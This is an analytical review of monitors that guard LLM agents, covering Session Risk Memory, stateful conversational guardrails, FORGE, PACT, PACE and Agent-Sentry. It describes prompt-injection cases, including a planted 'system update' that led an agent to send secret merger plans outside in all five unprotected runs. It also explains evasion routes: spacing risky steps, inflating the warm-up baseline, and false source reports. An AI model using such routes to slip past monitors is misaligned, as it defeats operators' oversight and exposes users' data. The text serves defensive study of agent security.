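ILION checks whether an action suits the agent's assigned role, such as finance assistant. It turns the keywords in the action into a list of 21 numbers and uses them to compute four safety scores between 0 and 1. If any score falls below its threshold, ILION blocks the action. Session Risk Memory defines the action's risk, g, as 1 minus the lowest of the four scores.

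### How the score changes

Some jobs look risky all the time. A security analyst who reviews access rights will produce high values of g during ordinary work. The monitor therefore spends the first three turns, each of which is one action, estimating what is normal for the session:

baseline = 0.4 × g + 0.6 × previous baseline.

After the third turn the baseline stays fixed. From then on, only risk above it counts:

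excess = max(0, g − baseline).

The session's risk score, R, is an exponential average of these excesses:

R = 0.75 × previous R + 0.25 × excess.

The monitor flags the session once R reaches 0.20, and the flag stays on regardless of what the agent does next. If every action has the same excess e, the score after n scored turns is e × (1 − 0.75ⁿ). The table shows two such sessions.

| Excess on every turn | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Turn 7 | Limit |
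|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.173 | 0.205 (alarm) | 0.30 |
| 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.19 |

An excess of 0.30 raises the alarm on the fourth scored turn (turn 7 of the session). An excess of 0.19 never raises it, however many turns it lasts, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

Chitan also designed a drift term, which compares each action's list of 21 numbers with a running average of the earlier lists. But the lists are so sparse that almost any two different actions count as completely dissimilar, so Chitan gave the term a weight of zero. The only session state that affects decisions is the baseline, the score and the turn number. An update takes a median of 240 microseconds, most of it spent looking up the action's list, which the score doesn't use.

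### What the score leaves out

An excess loses a quarter of its remaining weight every turn, so half of it is gone after about two and a half turns. An attacker can exploit this by spacing out the risky steps. If each risky step has an excess of 0.50 and two harmless actions come between one risky step and the next, the fourth risky step raises the alarm. With three harmless actions between them, the score peaks at 0.183 and the attack can continue indefinitely without raising the alarm. The score also soon loses a payroll read, as a window of recent events does, while a one-bit flag would keep it.

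Removing the decay would not work either. Harmless actions vary around the baseline, and those above it add to the score while those below it subtract nothing, so without decay the total would rise in any long session until it set off an alarm. The score also lacks the statistical meaning of the likelihood ratio in port-scan detection, so the threshold of 0.20 doesn't correspond to any chosen error rate.

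Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *DreamGuard*. Their monitor combines a decaying average, which retains weak but persistent evidence, with the mean of the last few steps, which registers a brief rise. A separate score covers immediate danger. To set the alarm threshold, they record the highest combined score in each of a set of safe sessions and choose a value that only a small share of those sessions exceed.

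In a test on sessions from the same source, the monitor caught 96.3% of attacks and flagged 3.7% of harmless sessions. On AgentDojo, with the same threshold, it flagged 29.4% of harmless sessions, so a threshold calibrated on one kind of work may not suit another. On a third benchmark, removing the average and the recent mean lowered the detection rate from 77.2% to 70.1% and slightly raised the false positive rate.

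Session Risk Memory's warm-up also prevents it from scoring short sessions. Sessions A and B from the first section contain only three calls each, so both would end before scoring started. Only ILION's check of individual actions could stop the payroll email. Chitan accepts that the score misses attacks that begin on the first turn and leaves them to ILION.

Because the baseline is subtracted, the same behavior can trigger an alarm in one session and not in another. Suppose an attack keeps g at 0.65. If the baseline is 0.10, the excess is 0.55 and the alarm comes on turn 5. If the baseline is 0.50, the excess is 0.15 and the alarm never comes. An attacker who makes the first three actions look moderately risky, without triggering ILION, can therefore take riskier actions later in the session without raising the alarm. The third action matters most because it determines 40% of the baseline.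 If the baseline is above 0.80, the score can't reach the threshold, since g is at most 1.

### The test on 80 sessions

Chitan tested the system on 40 attack sessions and 40 harmless ones, each six or seven turns long. In 16 of the attacks, the agent gradually widens its queries of internal data and finally uploads a copy to an outside server. In 11, it collects permissions and turns off audit logs. In the other 13, it skips required approvals and eventually makes unauthorized transactions.

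ILION caught all 40 attacks without any memory, because at least one action in each was suspicious enough to block. The test therefore can't show whether the score catches attacks that a monitor without memory would miss. The reported benefit of the score is fewer false alarms.

| | ILION alone | ILION with the score, as reported | ILION with the score, as the stated rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
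| Attacks caught (of 40) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless sessions flagged (of 40) | 2 | 0 | At least 2 |
| Mean turn of detection | 4.05 | 4.45 | At most 3.93 |

The reported figures don't follow from the rule Chitan states for the combined system. Under that rule, the system blocks a session if ILION blocks any action *or* the score reaches 0.20. A second trigger can add alarms or make them earlier, but it can't cancel or delay one, so the two harmless sessions that ILION flagged should have stayed flagged. And since the score fired before ILION in five of the attacks, the mean turn of detection should have fallen from 4.05 to 3.93 or lower.

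The figures would make sense if they described the score alone, with ILION's blocks ignored, but then nothing would protect the first three turns. An average of 4.45 would also mean that at least 22 of the 40 alarms came on turn 4, the first turn on which the score can raise one. The score is meant to detect a slow build-up, but an alarm that early requires a single excess of 0.80, which is a sudden jump. The average itself is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for the three attack types give a combined average of 4.78.

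Later publications don't resolve the problem. Chitan's paper has only one listed version, from March 22, 2026. *PCL-Bench v1*, a later data release from the same project, includes Session Risk Memory as one of three protective layers but gives no revised rule or new results for it. Chitan has published the session definitions and result files, which may let others work out which rule produced the figures.

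Even if the zero is right, it is weak evidence, because no false alarms in 40 sessions is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 9%. The harmless sessions also seem to have been easy to classify. In the companion paper, *ILION* (2026), Chitan tested ILION on 380 single actions, and it wrongly blocked 7.9% of the harmless ones. If such errors were independent, ILION would flag about 39% of harmless sessions with six actions, but it flagged 5% of the harmless sessions in the 80-session test.

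### Three signals from a conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested a different risk score on far more sessions. They study what they call conversational risk accumulation, in which a chat becomes harmful over several turns although each message looks acceptable. Their sessions are conversations rather than sequences of tool calls, but the monitor faces the same choice of what to remember. It tracks three signals:

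- semantic drift, or how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose;
- information accumulation, or how much the model has revealed about each person, organization or place;
- compliance gradient, or how quickly the model's refusals have declined over the last six turns.

The second signal gives more weight to sensitive facts and rises faster as a profile nears completion. For a person, the monitor tracks six attributes: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. If all six were equally sensitive, revealing three would bring the signal to only one eighth of its maximum. To save memory in long sessions, the monitor can let old disclosures decay or keep only the riskiest entries. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that short windows may miss a person who is mentioned on turn 5 and again on turn 45.

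The simplest version of the monitor scales the signals and adds them with hand-chosen weights of 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for information and 0.20 for the compliance gradient. A second version, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that receives the three signals and five other measurements on each turn, such as the length of the model's reply. It carries a fixed-length list of numbers from one turn to the next and learns from labeled sessions how to update that list.

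Mishra and colleagues compare detectors by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the section on hosts. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless sessions score 0.5 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless session, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 does worse than guessing, because it tends to score harmless sessions higher than attacks.

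The first test used 1,200 sessions with eight user turns each, built from templates. Half were attacks, and half were benign counterparts on the same topics. The second test used templates that a language model had reworded. The third used 750 attack dialogues written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns.

| What the monitor uses | Template sessions | Reworded sessions | Human-written dialogues |
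|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Full transcript | 1.000 (GPT-4o-mini) | 1.000 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.997 (Qwen3Guard) |

On the template sessions, the weighted sum did little better than guessing. At a setting meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two thirds of the harmless sessions. Most of the trouble came from attacks in which users gathered facts about a person, where the sum scored only 0.159. It did almost perfectly when users split a forbidden request into parts (0.985) or wore down the model's refusals (1.000). The benign twins of the fact-gathering attacks asked about public figures such as Marie Curie, and the monitor counted the many names and places in the answers as disclosures, although they revealed nothing private.

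The sum scored 0.063 on human-written dialogues, meaning it gave the ordinary chat a higher score than the attack in about 94% of pairs. In a very similar test, Mishra and colleagues blame the drift signal, because ordinary chats wander between topics while these attacks stay on one. Drift can't be the whole explanation, since it scored 0.616 on its own on the human-written dialogues.

CRA-Net did much better with a small memory, but its drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests that it had partly learned the wording of the templates. It also depends on having been trained on the type of attack. When Mishra and colleagues withheld each of the three types from training in turn and tested on it, CRA-Net scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on split requests and 0.000 on fact gathering. In the last case, it ranked every harmless session above every attack.

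A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a given threshold. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.919 on the human-written dialogues, but at the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set on reworded sessions, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but to choose one, an operator needs labeled examples of both attacks and ordinary chats from real use.

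The paper reports that Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations, has an AUROC of 0.997 on full transcripts. It also reports that Qwen3Guard flags every ordinary chat at a setting that catches 90% of the attacks. These results are incompatible, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### When length gives the answer away

Mishra and colleagues built their own sessions partly because they found a flaw in an older data set, CoSafe. The version they used has 750 gradual attacks, each with three turns, and 1,050 comparison sessions, each with one turn, so a program can separate the two groups perfectly just by counting turns. The weighted sum scored 0.9999 on this data, but only 0.083 when they replaced the comparison sessions with ordinary three-turn chats. Many of the original comparison sessions were also direct attacks.

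A threshold chosen on such data fails in practice. Mishra and colleagues derived a threshold of 0.018 from CoSafe, and all 120 ordinary chats in their first check scored above it.

Risk scores are especially prone to this confound. A monitor that flags a session when its score first crosses a threshold in effect judges the session by its highest score so far, which can't fall as turns are added. Even with decay, a harmless session of 200 turns has more chances to cross the threshold than one of seven. Chitan's attack and harmless sessions were about equally long, so length didn't help tell them apart in that test. But the test can't show how often Session Risk Memory would raise false alarms in long sessions.

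### Reading a score

A risk score is easy to read but doesn't identify the events that raised it. In Session Risk Memory, a score of 0.205 could come from four actions in a row, each with an excess of 0.30, or from a single action with an excess of 0.82. An analyst would look for a gradual escalation in the first case and for one dangerous call in the second.

The monitor could recover this information if it also stored each turn's excess next to the tool call. Because the score is a weighted sum, each call's share is easy to compute. In the case of four equal excesses, the calls contribute 0.032, 0.042, 0.056 and 0.075, from oldest to newest. The last ten turns carry about 94% of the total weight, so the log could be short. The log would still not show why ILION rated a call as risky. For that, the monitor would have to record which of ILION's four scores was lowest, and a user would learn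 very little from a name like "Identity Resonance Score".

Mishra and colleagues propose that the monitor attach a *decision certificate* to each alarm. In their example, the score is 0.61, of which drift contributed 0.28, information 0.22 and declining refusals 0.11. The certificate also lists a newly mentioned confidential item, "Project Orion", and a rise in drift since turn 4. The monitor therefore has to store the three signals separately, along with the names of the items involved, which takes more memory than storing the score alone. The certificate should leave out exact thresholds, because an attacker could use them to stay just below the alarm.

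## A graph of events: FORGE

A risk score records how suspicious a session has become, but not which event influenced which. FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, stores these links in an event graph and checks each proposed tool call against written rules. The team called an earlier version PCAS, for "policy compiler for agentic systems".

### Events, order and rules

FORGE distinguishes three kinds of event: messages, tool calls and tool results. It wraps the functions that agents use to call a model, run a tool or contact another agent. When a model produces a reply, the wrapper adds the reply to the graph as a node and draws an edge to it from every message the model received. A tool result gets an edge from the call that produced it. Each message has its own identifier, so two messages with the same text stay separate.

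If a path of edges leads from one event to another, the earlier event *happened before* the later one and may have influenced it. If no path connects them, the graph does not determine their order. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced this kind of order in 1978 for networks of computers without a common clock, which agents working in parallel resemble. The *backward slice* of an action is the set of all events that happened before it, so it contains everything that could have influenced the action. FORGE computes this slice before it decides whether to allow a call.

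Policy authors write the rules in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. One example policy lets an agent submit a request to the FDA, the US drug regulator, only if one of the user's supervisors has approved it. Two rules define "supervises":

- s supervises e if s manages e;
- s supervises e if s manages someone who supervises e.

Because the definition refers to itself, it covers a reporting chain of any length. Datalog always reaches a single answer, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of recorded facts. FORGE runs an action only if a rule permits it and no rule denies it.

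### Session A, step by step

The rule most relevant to sessions A and B blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted input and secret data may have influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues call this policy "toxic flow". In plain words, its rules are:

- an event is untrusted if it is a tool result from an untrusted source;
- an event is untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event;
- the same two rules, with "secret" in place of "untrusted";
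- deny an email to an outside address if the message that requested it is both untrusted and secret.

The table shows how the labels spread in session A, which ends with an attempt to email payroll data to an outside address.

| Event | Edges from | Untrusted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User's request | None | No | No |
| 2. Model asks for the web page | 1 | No | No |
| 3. Text of the web page | 2 | Yes, by its source | No |
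| 4. Model asks for the payroll file | 1, 2, 3 | Yes, through 3 | No |
| 5. Contents of the payroll file | 4 | Yes, through 4 | Yes, by its source |
| 6. Model asks to send the email | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes |

Event 5 counts as untrusted even though nobody tampered with the payroll file, because the web page may have prompted the agent to open it. Event 6 has both labels and the recipient is outside the company, so FORGE denies the call.

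This rule takes its labels from earlier events, so it could miss a tool that reads a secret and sends it in a single call. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside. Its monitor therefore checks each call using the labels the session would have after it. A FORGE policy could cover the same case by treating any call to such a tool as secret.

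### What the guarantee covers

Palumbo and colleagues prove that no action the policy forbids will run, as long as two conditions hold. The first, *complete mediation*, is that every action passes through the monitor before it takes effect. The second, *faithful observation*, is that the record is accurate and complete about every fact that matters to the verdict. If the edges from the web page to events 4 and 6 were both missing, FORGE would let the payroll email through. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if an attacker's instructions control the agent completely.

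Agents that can run code may violate either condition. A script might pass data to another program through a file, or open a network connection of its own, and FORGE would record neither. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such channels from the guarantee and suggest blocking them with a sandbox or recording them by other means.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the policy is right. Some FORGE rules rely on a language model to judge a piece of text, and observation counts as faithful if FORGE records the model's answer, even when the answer is wrong. Translating a written policy into Datalog can also introduce mistakes. The team had a language model translate an airline's policy five times. Two translations passed all 15 test runs, as the team's own version did, and the other three failed one, two and five runs. In seven of these eight failures, FORGE blocked a legitimate cancellation.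 The main cause was that the translations, which FORGE enforced correctly, demanded an accepted reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only when the customer relies on travel insurance.

### When the graph reduces to two flags

FORGE can't observe which messages a model used to write a reply, so it treats the reply as depending on every message in the model's context. In an ordinary session the context contains everything so far, so the backward slice of each action is the whole session up to that point. Dependence explosion on hosts has the same cause.

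Once an untrusted result has appeared, every later reply is untrusted, and secrets spread in the same way. A monitor could therefore replace the graph with the two bits that the section on flags described for the Rule of Two. For a single agent with one growing context, blocking outside emails once both bits are on gives the same decisions as the toxic-flow rule. The graph takes far more space. If each reply makes one tool call, the kth reply has 2k − 1 messages before it in the context, each with an edge to it. The edges into m replies then add up to m², or 10,000 in a session of 100 calls.

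Kravchenko and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, which they call "collapse". Their monitor gives a session a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its data and t is a level of trust. When a new result enters the context, the monitor combines the two labels:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

After n results with labels a₁ to aₙ, a session that began with label L₀ has the label

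L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ.

This label doesn't depend on the order of the results, and it can only become stricter. Suppose session A starts with the user, the payroll office and the vendor as permitted readers. The web page lowers the trust level, and the payroll file removes the vendor from the permitted readers. Emails to the vendor are then forbidden for the rest of the session. With three possible readers and two trust levels, the label fits in four bits and can tighten at most four times.

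Session B has the same events and edges as session A, so the toxic-flow rule blocks the vendor's price list as well. A different rule over these labels wouldn't help, because they are identical in both sessions.

Other researchers have encountered the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly each part of the input influenced an output, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no facts in Datalog with probabilities.

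The graph and the flags give different results if the agent starts again with an empty context. Its new replies have no edges from the old reads, so the labels disappear without any special rule, whereas permanent flags would stay on. If the agent instead continues from a summary of its earlier work, the labels carry over, because the summary is a model reply that depends on everything before it.

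### Separate contexts and approvals

A team of agents has several contexts. Suppose one agent reads the vendor's web page while another reads the payroll file and emails it to the company's outside accountant. If the agents exchanged no messages, the web page is not in the email's backward slice, and the toxic-flow rule allows the email. A monitor that kept a single pair of flags for the whole team would block it. If the web reader had first sent the payroll agent a summary of the page, the summary would have carried the "untrusted" label, and FORGE would block the email.

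A monitor could still check this one rule without the graph by keeping two flags for each agent and copying them with every message. The graph is more useful when a rule concerns particular events, or when nobody has chosen the rules in advance.

Kravchenko and colleagues create separate contexts on purpose. When an agent needs to read untrusted content, their system can start a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the content and returns only a value from a fixed list, such as "in stock" or "sold out". The original agent never receives the content, so its label doesn't change and it can still send email afterward. An instruction planted in the content could still make the copy return the wrong value, so the operator has to decide whether to trust the answer. In tests, agents protected by this system completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected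 runs.

A general flag is also too coarse for approvals. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a team of five agents that assesses whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. Their policy lets only one agent query the FDA's database, and only after a supervisor has approved this within that agent's current context. Each time another agent hands over a new drug, a new context begins and the old approval no longer counts. With a single "approved" flag for the whole team, the first approval would have covered every later query.

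The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. The runs covered three questions, and the agents answered correctly in every run. However, the denial message told the agent to keep requesting approval until it was granted. The test therefore shows that FORGE can enforce a required step, but not that the approval protected anything.

In another deployment, FORGE governs four agents that handle one person's private life, manager, projects and clients. The projects agent may share unreleased results with a client's agent only if a vice president's approval is in the backward slice of the reply. No wording can get around this rule. Another rule, which stops the personal agent from revealing why its owner is busy, relies on a language model to check each reply, so a cleverly worded answer might pass. In the team's example, FORGE rejected the agent's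 first answer because it mentioned doctor's appointments, and the second gave only the free and busy times.

### Events without a single order

The graph also doesn't impose an order on events that have none. In a test with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot Chat, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scan had covered every edit. A scan covers an edit only if the edit is in the scan's backward slice, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing later. In one example, the agent wrote a search function that would have let an attacker insert database commands. FORGE denied the upload, and the agent ran the scan, which found the flaw. After the agent fixed it, the code passed a second scan and a check for exposed passwords, and the agent could publish.

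If an agent always waited for one tool call's result before requesting the next, one bit would be enough for the scan rule, as it is for the contract rule. But models often request several tool calls at once. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents did so in about a third of the airline turns that used tools. If a model requests an edit and a scan in the same reply, neither result depends on the other. A log would still list one first, so the scan might appear to cover an edit that the tool had not yet made. A rule that requires a path from the edit's result to the scan's result would not accept that scan.

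### Reading a denial

When FORGE blocks an email under the toxic-flow rule, it returns an explanation that the "action would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input" and advice not to email outside addresses. A person can then follow the edges back from event 6 to the payroll file and the web page. A monitor with two flags could also identify these sources if it stored them alongside the flags, but it would not have the path from them to event 6. Since every reply depends on the whole context, the path can't show whether the web page caused the email.

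*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar graph to investigate sessions after the fact. An investigator finds where a risk entered, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks details such as permissions. The security team in the second section, which learned halfway through a session that attackers had taken over a website, could trace forward through such a graph to find every agent that the site may have influenced. Li and colleagues also record the agent's goals, reasoning and decisions, because the same file deletion may follow from a user's request or from a planted instruction.

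A clear denial can also help the agent. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on τ²-bench. The agent's instructions included the written policy whether or not FORGE was running. On airline tasks where FORGE denied at least one call, agents succeeded in 69.7% of runs, compared with 38.6% for the same tasks and models without FORGE. On airline tasks where it denied nothing, the success rate was 84.8% with or without FORGE.

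### Five attacks and five failures

To test the toxic-flow rule, Palumbo and colleagues gave a GPT-4.1-mini agent access to classified files and email. The user asked about a company's conflicts of interest. The relevant file contained a planted "system update" with the claim that executives had authorized the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent sent the plans in all five runs when it had only a written instruction not to leak data, and in none of the runs with FORGE.

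The rule would stop any such email, so the small number of runs matters less here than it would for a statistical detector. But the test gives no evidence that the graph was necessary. The team also tried a traditional clearance policy, under which an agent may read only files at or below its own level and write only to people at or above it. This policy needs no session state and also stopped all five attacks at both clearance levels tested.

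The harmless task was also easy. The agent had to email a summary of a secret report to a colleague with the right clearance, and did so in every run. The toxic-flow rule applies only to outside recipients, so this task could not have triggered it, and the test had no counterpart to session B.

Runs took 5.3 seconds on average without FORGE, 7.6 and 7.9 seconds with the clearance policy, and 11.1 seconds with the toxic-flow rule. Some of the extra time came from agents retrying after a denial. Each run cost less than half a cent. In the drug-safety test, FORGE raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

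### AgentDojo: labels against arguments

The AgentDojo benchmark shows more clearly how much enforcement reduces the work an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues used its built-in agent with GPT-4o and ran each configuration 5,230 times, including 4,745 runs with an attack. They compared two policies, both enforced by FORGE. The *information-flow policy*, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks every consequential action once the context contains untrusted content. It also blocks confidential data from going to anyone not cleared to receive it. The *provenance policy* checks where the arguments of each call came from. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's task after each batch of tool results.

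| | Reminder only | With information-flow policy | With provenance policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 33.2% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 72.5% | 34.4% | 63.8% |
| Mean time per run | 5.93 s | 10.18 s | 7.70 s |

Even the 0.9% figure overstates the harm. In 33 of the 43 attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful under the provenance policy, the agent attempted the attacker's calls but FORGE blocked them all. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involved no tool call for FORGE to check.

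The information-flow policy blocks so much useful work because its labels apply to the whole context. If a user asks an agent to read some emails and then send a summary to a named colleague, the policy blocks the summary because the emails are untrusted. The provenance policy allows it because the colleague's address appears in the user's request. In general, the provenance policy lets an agent send data after reading untrusted content only if the destination comes from the user, the operator's records or another trusted source. For actions such as deletions, the user must also have asked for that kind of action, and the specific target must be authorized.

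Sometimes the request doesn't name the target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the file listing and checks that the agent chose it. An agent might delete the right file, then list the files again and delete the new largest one. To prevent this, the policy denies a deletion if any listing in the context shows a different file as the largest.

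In 485 runs without an attack, the information-flow policy denied at least one call in 287, a false positive rate of 59%, and the provenance policy did so in 151, a rate of 31%. Agents still completed the task after a denial in 36 of the 151 runs under the provenance policy, compared with 10 of the 287 under the information-flow policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because, as Kravchenko and colleagues note, the full system can hide untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions, and AgentDojo's built-in agent doesn't do this.

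The graph's edges contribute little to the improvement. Each AgentDojo session has one agent, so "may depend on untrusted content" is again a single flag. The provenance policy does better because it stores actual values, such as the addresses in the user's request, and compares them with the call's arguments.

FORGE still can't distinguish session A from session B under the rules that Palumbo and colleagues list, because both emails go to the same outside address. If the user asked for an email to that address, the policy allows both emails, including the one with payroll data. If the address came only from the web page, it blocks both, including the one with the price list.

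## Recording where each argument came from

FORGE's provenance policy checks where the arguments of each call came from, but it treats sessions A and B alike because both emails go to the same address. To tell them apart, a monitor also has to check where the body of the email came from.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that applies a separate rule to the origin of each argument. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that checks only whether web content influenced the call must either block such calls, so that the boss never receives the summary, or allow them, so that an instruction planted on the page can redirect the email to an attacker.

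### A tag on every value

PACT gives each value a tag with three parts:

- its sources, meaning everything that contributed to it;
- its trust level, which from highest to lowest is "trusted" (for constants set by the agent's software), "user", "tool output" or "external";
- its open obligations, meaning steps that must still happen before the agent may use it, such as removing names.

When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

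merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩,

where O is the set of sources, τ the trust level and B the set of obligations. Combining values therefore never raises trust or drops a source. Kravchenko and colleagues' session labels tighten in a similar way, but PACT's tags belong to single values, so reading one untrusted page doesn't affect the rest of the session.

Each tool has a contract that assigns a role to every argument. A "target" says where an action is directed, for example a recipient, a web address or a file path. "Content" is text such as the body of a message. The other roles cover commands, passwords and keys, the selection of an object, and settings that change how a tool behaves. Before a call runs, PACT checks three things for each argument:

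- its trust level is at least the minimum in the contract;
- none of its sources is on the contract's list of forbidden sources for that argument;
- it has no open obligations.

PACT blocks the call if any argument fails its check. A contract can name a trusted procedure, such as a confirmation, that removes one objection to using a value in certain roles. The value still keeps its list of sources, and confirming it as a recipient doesn't allow its use as a command.

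### The two sessions again

Suppose the user named the outside address in the request. The email tool's contract requires "user" trust for the recipient and does not allow the payroll file as a source for the body.

| Argument | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Source: user's request. Passes | Source: user's request. Passes |
| Body | Source: payroll file. Fails | Source: web page. Passes |
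| Verdict | Block | Allow |

If the agent adds a single salary to the price list, the merged tag contains both sources and PACT blocks the email. If the outside address came from the web page instead of the user, PACT blocks both emails because of the recipient.

Only the list of forbidden sources protects the payroll file here. Fan and colleagues designed the trust levels to stop attackers from taking control of an action, not to keep secrets. An internal payroll system may well rank above a public web page, so a minimum trust level strict enough to keep out the price list could still let the salaries through. The designer therefore has to name the payroll file explicitly. The ban also applies to every recipient, so the company's own accountant couldn't receive the file without a confirmation.

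Fan and colleagues first tested the rules with correct tags they supplied themselves. In 17 scenarios, PACT allowed all nine harmless actions and blocked all eight attacks. They also built simplified versions of two earlier systems, FIDES and CaMeL. The simplified FIDES blocked three harmless actions and missed five attacks. The simplified CaMeL, which keeps untrusted content away from the model that plans the agent's actions, caught every attack but blocked six harmless actions. Every scenario tests whether untrusted content reaches a sensitive argument, which is what PACT checks, so its perfect score mainly confirms that the rules work as designed.

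Removing parts of PACT is more informative. When one trust threshold for all of a tool's arguments replaced separate roles, the share of harmless tasks that succeeded fell from 100% to 40%. When PACT no longer kept the sources from earlier steps, the share of attacks it blocked fell from 100% to 80%. Web text that had passed through a summarizing tool then looked like the tool's own output.

### Text that has passed through a model

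The table above lists only one source for the body in session B. But the model had also read the payroll file by the time it wrote the email, and a monitor outside the model can't observe which text the model used. PACT's guarantee assumes that a tag never omits a source. When a model writes the text, only a tag that lists everything in the model's context is sure to meet that condition. FORGE treats each reply this way. With such tags, the payroll file would be a source of both emails, and PACT would block both.

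A monitor therefore has to infer where the text came from to tell the sessions apart, and it will sometimes be wrong. It can let salary data leave the company if it misses a link, or block the price list if it infers a link that doesn't exist.

Some links between an argument and its source are much harder to find than others. If the agent copies a column of salaries from the payroll file, a text search will find the match. If it writes that pay in the sales team rose by 4%, that figure may not appear anywhere in the file. If something on the web page leads the agent to open the payroll file, the page has influenced the call even though none of the call's text came from the page.

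PACT first looks for exact matches to each argument in the user's messages, then in earlier tool results. Next, it applies rules for recognizable transformations and merges the tags of the values involved. A language model classifies most of the remaining arguments. On 20 real tools, PACT identified the origin correctly in 77.4% of cases and assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments. The wrong origins were mainly in chains from a web page to an email, which is the pattern in session B.

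Scattered mistakes about roles do limited harm. PACT still blocked 94.5% of attacks when Fan and colleagues gave random wrong roles to 10% of arguments, but only 40% when they labeled every target as content.

### Searching for copies

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, also called PACE, that traces arguments by matching them with earlier values. Just before a call runs, PACE freezes the arguments so that the agent can't change them, and compares each one with values it recorded earlier in the session. If an argument matches an earlier value, PACE links the argument to that value and to everything that influenced it. If there is no match, PACE creates a new entry with no history.

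A second search can recognize protected values after changes in capitalization or spacing, and when they appear in standard encodings or as hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses paraphrases, translations, arithmetic changes and short fragments. It also produces false matches when a protected value is short and common. A salary of 50,000, for instance, could match the price of a machine on the vendor's list.

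PACE then looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an action that the operator has classified as unsafe. In practice, if it finds one, it blocks the whole call. It could in principle break the path by removing one argument, but only if the operator guaranteed that the argument had no effect on whether the agent made the call, which is rarely possible when a model chose the call. PACE keeps a separate history for each argument but has no roles like PACT's, so a price list copied from a web page can get an email blocked just as a recipient copied from the page can.

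On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the path check found such a path in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. PACE avoids blocking most of an agent's work because it also has an authority check, which compares a call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. If the authority check approves a call, PACE can let it run despite the path. PACE's guarantee that no recorded path leads from untrusted data to an unsafe action then doesn't cover that call.

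The authority check also provides most of the protection. In a test on 198 AgentDojo cases, 37.4% of attacks succeeded without PACE, and either check alone reduced this to zero. The authority check is based on what the user permitted, so it can stop a hijacked payment even if PACE has lost the record of where the account number came from. It helps less with session A if the user did ask for an email to that address, because PACE must still detect that the body contains protected data.

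### Asking the model for its sources

Alternatively, the agent's model can report the origin itself. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds two required fields to each argument, one for where the value came from and one for whether the model copied, derived or generated it. The monitor, also called Agent-Sentry, removes these fields before the tool runs. It then builds a graph whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. For each argument, an edge links the source of the value to the call.

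A model under an attacker's influence may report a false source, so Agent-Sentry checks the reports against the text. If the model attributes an account number to the user, for example, the monitor can check whether the number appears in an untrusted email instead. This works for copied values but not for rewritten ones. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks reduce dependence on the model's reports but do not remove it.

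Agent-Sentry learns from recorded sessions which patterns are normal, rather than using a handwritten policy. One version trains a statistical classifier on 17 measurements, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources and the number of untrusted sources a value passed through in a row. Another version combines eleven yes-or-no tests. Both check unclear cases against a list of argument values seen in earlier harmless sessions and then, if necessary, use a language model to judge whether the call fits the user's request.

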